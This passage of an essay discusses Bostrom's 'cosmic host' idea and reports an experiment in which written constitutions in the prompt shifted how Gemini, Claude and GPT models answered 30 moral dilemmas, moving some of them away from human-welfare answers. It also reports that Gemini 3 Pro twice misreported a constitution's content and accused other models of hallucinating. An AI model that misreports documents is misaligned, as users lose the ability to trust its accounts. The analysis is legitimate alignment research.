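Even a norm with real authority is little help to people who do not know what it is. Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, and be modest and willing to learn. He thinks the norms might be simple enough to sum up as "loving kindness". The later analysis proposes its own minimal list: holding accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that can matter morally, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with peers, and avoiding irreversible steps.

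These lists look rather like the values of a thoughtful person in the twenty-first century. That does not make them wrong, but they may be human ethics with whatever seemed too local removed. More speculative guesses tend to cancel out, like the unknown effects of saving the child in the pond. For example, the host might want us to settle empty planets or to leave them untouched. Humility might lead a species to announce itself to its neighbours or to keep quiet.

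So the host can guide us only through norms it is more likely to endorse than their opposites, and humans already have reasons to follow most of these. Bostrom gives the example of rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into the house, as a way of cooperating with "the great unknown". People who rescue bees generally do it for the bee's sake. The rescue takes a minute, so even a small chance that such cooperation works may be enough to justify it, but the same chance would not justify handing over a planet.

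### Constitutions for language models

AI companies write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) objects that such a document can focus almost entirely on human welfare and ignore animals, AI systems and the values of a cosmic host. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (March 2026), by the same author as the five-assumption analysis, reports on whether a different constitution would change a model's answers. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds.

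The experiment began with a 37-clause constitution based on public descriptions of an early constitution from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Six artificial delegates proposed amendments to every clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the delegates represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist and virtue ethics, the Kyoto School of Buddhist philosophy, and the cosmic host. A language model then combined the 222 amendments into two constitutions, one with a 10 per cent probability that the host exists and the other with a 90 per cent probability.

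The author put these constitutions into the models' prompts and posed 30 moral dilemmas, which language models had written using science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Each model could choose the answer that favoured human welfare, the one that reduced suffering, or the one that followed the host's supposed wishes. The author ran most tests three times.

With no constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18 per cent of the time. Two versions of Claude Opus chose it 3 to 7 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 between 0 and 11 per cent. Claude models tended to favour human welfare, and the GPT models preferred to reduce suffering. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent, and the 10 per cent constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic answer less often under the 90 per cent constitution than with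 no constitution at all. The same document affected three Claude models quite differently, as these changes in percentage points show:

| | Human welfare | Less suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

A written constitution can move a model away from human-centred answers without making it any more cosmic. Opus 4.5, for example, mostly switched from helping humans to reducing suffering. The numbers are also small, since Gemini's rise of 17 points amounts to about five of the 30 dilemmas and Opus 4.6's rise of 3 points to about one.

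The author then tried a constitution that did not mention aliens, simulations or human welfare, and that instructed the model to choose as if setting a policy for every similar reasoner. Compared with no constitution, cosmic answers rose 25 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 26 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The author takes this as a sign that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to words like "cosmic". That may be right, but the new constitution also dropped an absolute priority on preventing severe suffering, which could explain the rise. A better control, which the author suggests trying, would be a constitution of the same length and layout with nonsensical reasoning.

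The priority on suffering mattered in a dilemma called the Empathy Engine, in which trillions of simulated beings suffer for a cosmic purpose. Several models chose the cosmic answer when they had no constitution, but switched to preventing the suffering under the 90 per cent constitution. One version of the model Qwen3 justified the switch by arguing that minds that tolerated torture would be untrustworthy partners. This is a good argument, and it suggests that a cosmic standard might sometimes support the human reaction.

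The models also answered questions about decision theory. Under the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards treating its own choice as evidence of what others would do, and Opus 4.5 moved 12. Yet Opus 4.5's cosmic answers to the dilemmas rose by only 4 points. A model can apparently adopt the reasoning behind cosmic cooperation without giving the host's wishes much weight.

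The models could be unreliable in longer conversations. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy that was supposed to be more sympathetic to the host had given up by about the 24th turn. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro twice misreported the 10 per cent constitution as expressing near-certainty about the host, and in one run it accused the other models of "hallucinating a more comfortable document".

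### What human text can show about other minds

The experiment measured how prompts affect models, and it gives almost no evidence of what a cosmic host would want. Nobody knows the host's wishes, so an answer counted as cosmic if it matched the guess of the AI that wrote the scenario. Prompting is also a weak way to change a model's values, and training a model on the constitution might have a larger effect.

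The main problem, which more runs would not solve, is that the models learned from human text, in which nearly every alien and superintelligence is a human invention. Their makers then trained them to give answers that people would approve of. If a model would say that advanced aliens value cooperation whether or not they do, its answer is no evidence that they do, just as the human belief about parents and children was no evidence in the earlier calculation. Agreement among models would add little, because they learned from much of the same text. Their disagreements do not help either, since the answers differed largely by which company had made the model.

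Better evidence would come from artificial agents that had never seen human writing and had learned to trade and fight with one another from scratch. People would still have designed their world and chosen what to reward. But if such agents developed similar rules in thousands of very different worlds, it would be more plausible that distant civilisations had done so too. This would support the assumption about coordination, but it would not show that humans ought to follow the rules.
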